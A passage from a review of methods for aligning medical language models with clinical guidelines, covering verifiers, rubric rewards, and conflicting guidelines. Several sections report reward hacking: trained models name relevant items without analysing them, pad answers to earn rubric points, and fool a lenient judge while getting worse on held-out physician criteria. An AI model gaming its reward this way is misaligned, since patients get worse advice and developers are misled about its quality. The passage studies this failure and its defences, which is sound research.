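Voting alone accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Across seven medical tests, the weighted vote averaged 72.7%, compared with 70.0% for the plain vote and about 71% for verifiers trained with the older labelling shortcut. The passages and better labels help, but by less than the paper's headline gain of up to 13.5% suggests. Picking the best of 64 chains by verifier score also favours chains the verifier overrates, so a guarantee calibrated on single chains wouldn't apply to the chosen one.

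Yun and colleagues also checked step correctness. Two medical students and a physician marked 180 steps. On hard questions, Gemini's labels had a correlation of 0.71 with their marks, compared with 0.34 or less for the older labels. This is a large improvement, but the steps came from only six questions, and Gemini had the answers. The comparison doesn't show how well the trained verifier, which works without the answers, agrees with clinicians.

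They also fine-tuned Llama on the chains that the verifier scored highest. With a single chain, the fine-tuned model's average accuracy was 67.2%, slightly below the original's 68.8%. With 64 chains, the two models scored almost the same under a plain majority vote (75.0% against 74.9%) and when the verifier picked the best chain (76.8% against 77.0%). The fine-tuned model was 1 point ahead under the weighted vote, at 79.2%. Most of the guideline knowledge seems to have stayed in the verifier, so a user who ran the fine-tuned model without it would have gained almost nothing.

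When a guideline is a fixed procedure, an ordinary program can check the reasoning steps. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies this to risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers follow set rules to judge whether a medical study's design could have distorted its results. Rewarding each correct step gave F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than rewarding only the final label. The reward also doesn't depend on a model judge that could be fooled. However, most bedside decisions probably can't be reduced to rules this neatly.

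### Training on rubrics

Experts can also describe a good answer without specifying every step. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such descriptions in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several responses to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For about 20,000 medical questions, GPT-4o turned a reference answer into a rubric with an average of 7.5 criteria. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged which criteria each response met. If cⱼ is 1 when the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, then

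reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric below uses the weights from the experiments.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uses the standard formula | 1.0 |
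| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 |
| Explains why the patient gets only part of the total at first | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of the acidity | 0.3 |
| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 |

A response that recommends 400 mEq but does everything else right earns 4.3 of the 5.3 points (81%), while one that gives only the correct dose earns 19%.

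Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating, which worked better overall. They used this version to compare sources of rubrics, training a 7-billion-parameter model on HealthBench questions and testing it on others.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
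| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but physicians' rubrics did no better than ones a model derived from a good answer. Later results are more favourable to experts. In *ClinAlign* (2026), models trained on physician-edited rubrics scored higher than models trained on the unedited drafts. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which builds rubrics from criteria that several models agree on, cites benchmark results showing a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics.

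Neither comparison shows that the reasoning improved. In *ClinAlign*, scores on a medical reasoning test changed little, and the paper concludes that rubric training mainly made answers more helpful and safer. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score them, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. However, their science models scored up to 7% higher than models trained on GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test that doesn't need a model to score it.

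*FaithMed* (2026) applies rubrics to individual reasoning steps. A program first removes criteria that nearly every sample chain meets or nearly every one fails, because they give little training signal. A medical expert then edits the final list. However, a criterion that models almost never meet could be one that a clinician cares about.

### Learning to mention the criteria

GPT-4o-mini is a lenient judge of whether responses meet rubric criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used it as the judge when training a model on medical rubrics, then had three stronger judges re-examine each criterion it newly credited the model with meeting. The three judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the first check and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a fifth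 of the wrongly credited cases across all their runs, the response was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion.

A stronger judge doesn't correct a flawed rubric, though. After training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for getting facts right or leaving bad content out.

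*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the clearest test of mentioning expert knowledge without using it. It edits an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measures how the reward changes. A harmless paraphrase raises the reward by about 1 point.

| Edit to the answer | Change when the reward adds up separate criteria |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
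| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

An answer that drops its most important recommendation and adds a medical term can therefore score higher. Training had the expected effect. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

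The paper scores each model on criteria like those used in training and on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Criteria like those in training | Held-out physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
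| The same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The training looks successful only in the first column of scores. Clinicians still need to confirm this result, because a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both sets of scores. But judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they had no rubric.

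Grouping helps because a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. When the correct bicarbonate dose, the reason for a partial dose and the warning about overcorrection form one group, the response that recommends 400 mEq scores 51% instead of 81%. The rewritten groups also add conditions that cancel a group's points, such as delaying urgent care. These defences still recover less than 40% of the loss, because a response can make up for a failed group with points from other groups.

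Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric dataset did much better on the held-out physician criteria, scoring 66.3, but it lowered accuracy on MedQA from 65.2% to 59.5%. The higher score on the physician criteria still suggests that the problem came from turning the medical content into a sum of points rather than from the content itself.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut would be rewarded every time. They scored an 8-billion-parameter model with two judges, the one used in training and a stronger one from another company. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's late-training scores from 28.2% to 30.1% on difficult HealthBench questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on research questions. But without dropout, the model had peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%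 earlier in training, so stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did.

Finding that moment normally requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which compares the probability the model assigns to its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the best score from the panel of strong judges.

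Other defences change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training, using the model's errors on original and altered cases.

A rubric also loses much of its value as a test once a developer has trained a model on it. If a model had been trained on the T-FIX sepsis criteria, a high T-FIX score would be weak evidence of expert alignment, and clinicians would need to supply new criteria. Even good scores on held-out criteria measure only the explanation's text, so testing whether a model uses a patient's age still requires changing the age and checking whether the prediction changes.

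### Conflicting, outdated and missing guidelines

These methods all assume that the expert source is right for the patient, but often there isn't a single source. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted recommendations from guidelines for preventing cardiovascular disease into 124 clusters. The recommendations were consistent in only 44 of them. Conflicts also arise when a patient has several diseases and the guideline for one recommends a drug that the guideline for another warns against. The paper translates recommendations into pairs of conditions and actions and uses a logic solver to find contradictions. A clinician may still have to decide which recommendation matters more for the patient.

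Ordinary retrieval can hide such conflicts because it returns the most relevant passage without flagging that other sources disagree (*ARCagent*, 2026). The paper's system explicitly looks for disagreement. It answered 95.3% of questions correctly on a benchmark about chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), 6 percentage points more than a version that put retrieval first.

In 2007, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommended graded exercise therapy for many patients with the same illness, but in 2021 it advised against the therapy. If a system like Med-PRM retrieved the 2007 passage, its verifier might give a high score to a step that recommends the therapy and a low score to one that correctly advises against it. The score would not show that the passage was outdated. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) warns that a model given conflicting documents may favour the wrong one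 or blend them into a single answer.

If a system uses a flowchart in the prompt or a library of passages, the hospital can replace an outdated guideline by swapping the document. Updating is harder for a model trained on MedReason's explanations or on old rubrics, because the model has learned the old advice, and removing it probably means collecting new training data and retraining.

Some patients fall outside every guideline, so the blood-cancer system sensibly reserves its flowcharts for newly diagnosed patients with standard risk profiles. Gaps in training data are harder to notice. Wu and colleagues dropped about 10,000 questions because the question or answer contained no medical term to look up in the graph, for example when the answer was just a number. The bicarbonate question could easily have been one of them, so graph-based explanations may offer little help with doses. Med-PRM's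 retriever returns the highest-ranked passages even if none fits the patient. The verifier then has to rely on what it learned in training, but its score looks the same as one based on a relevant guideline.
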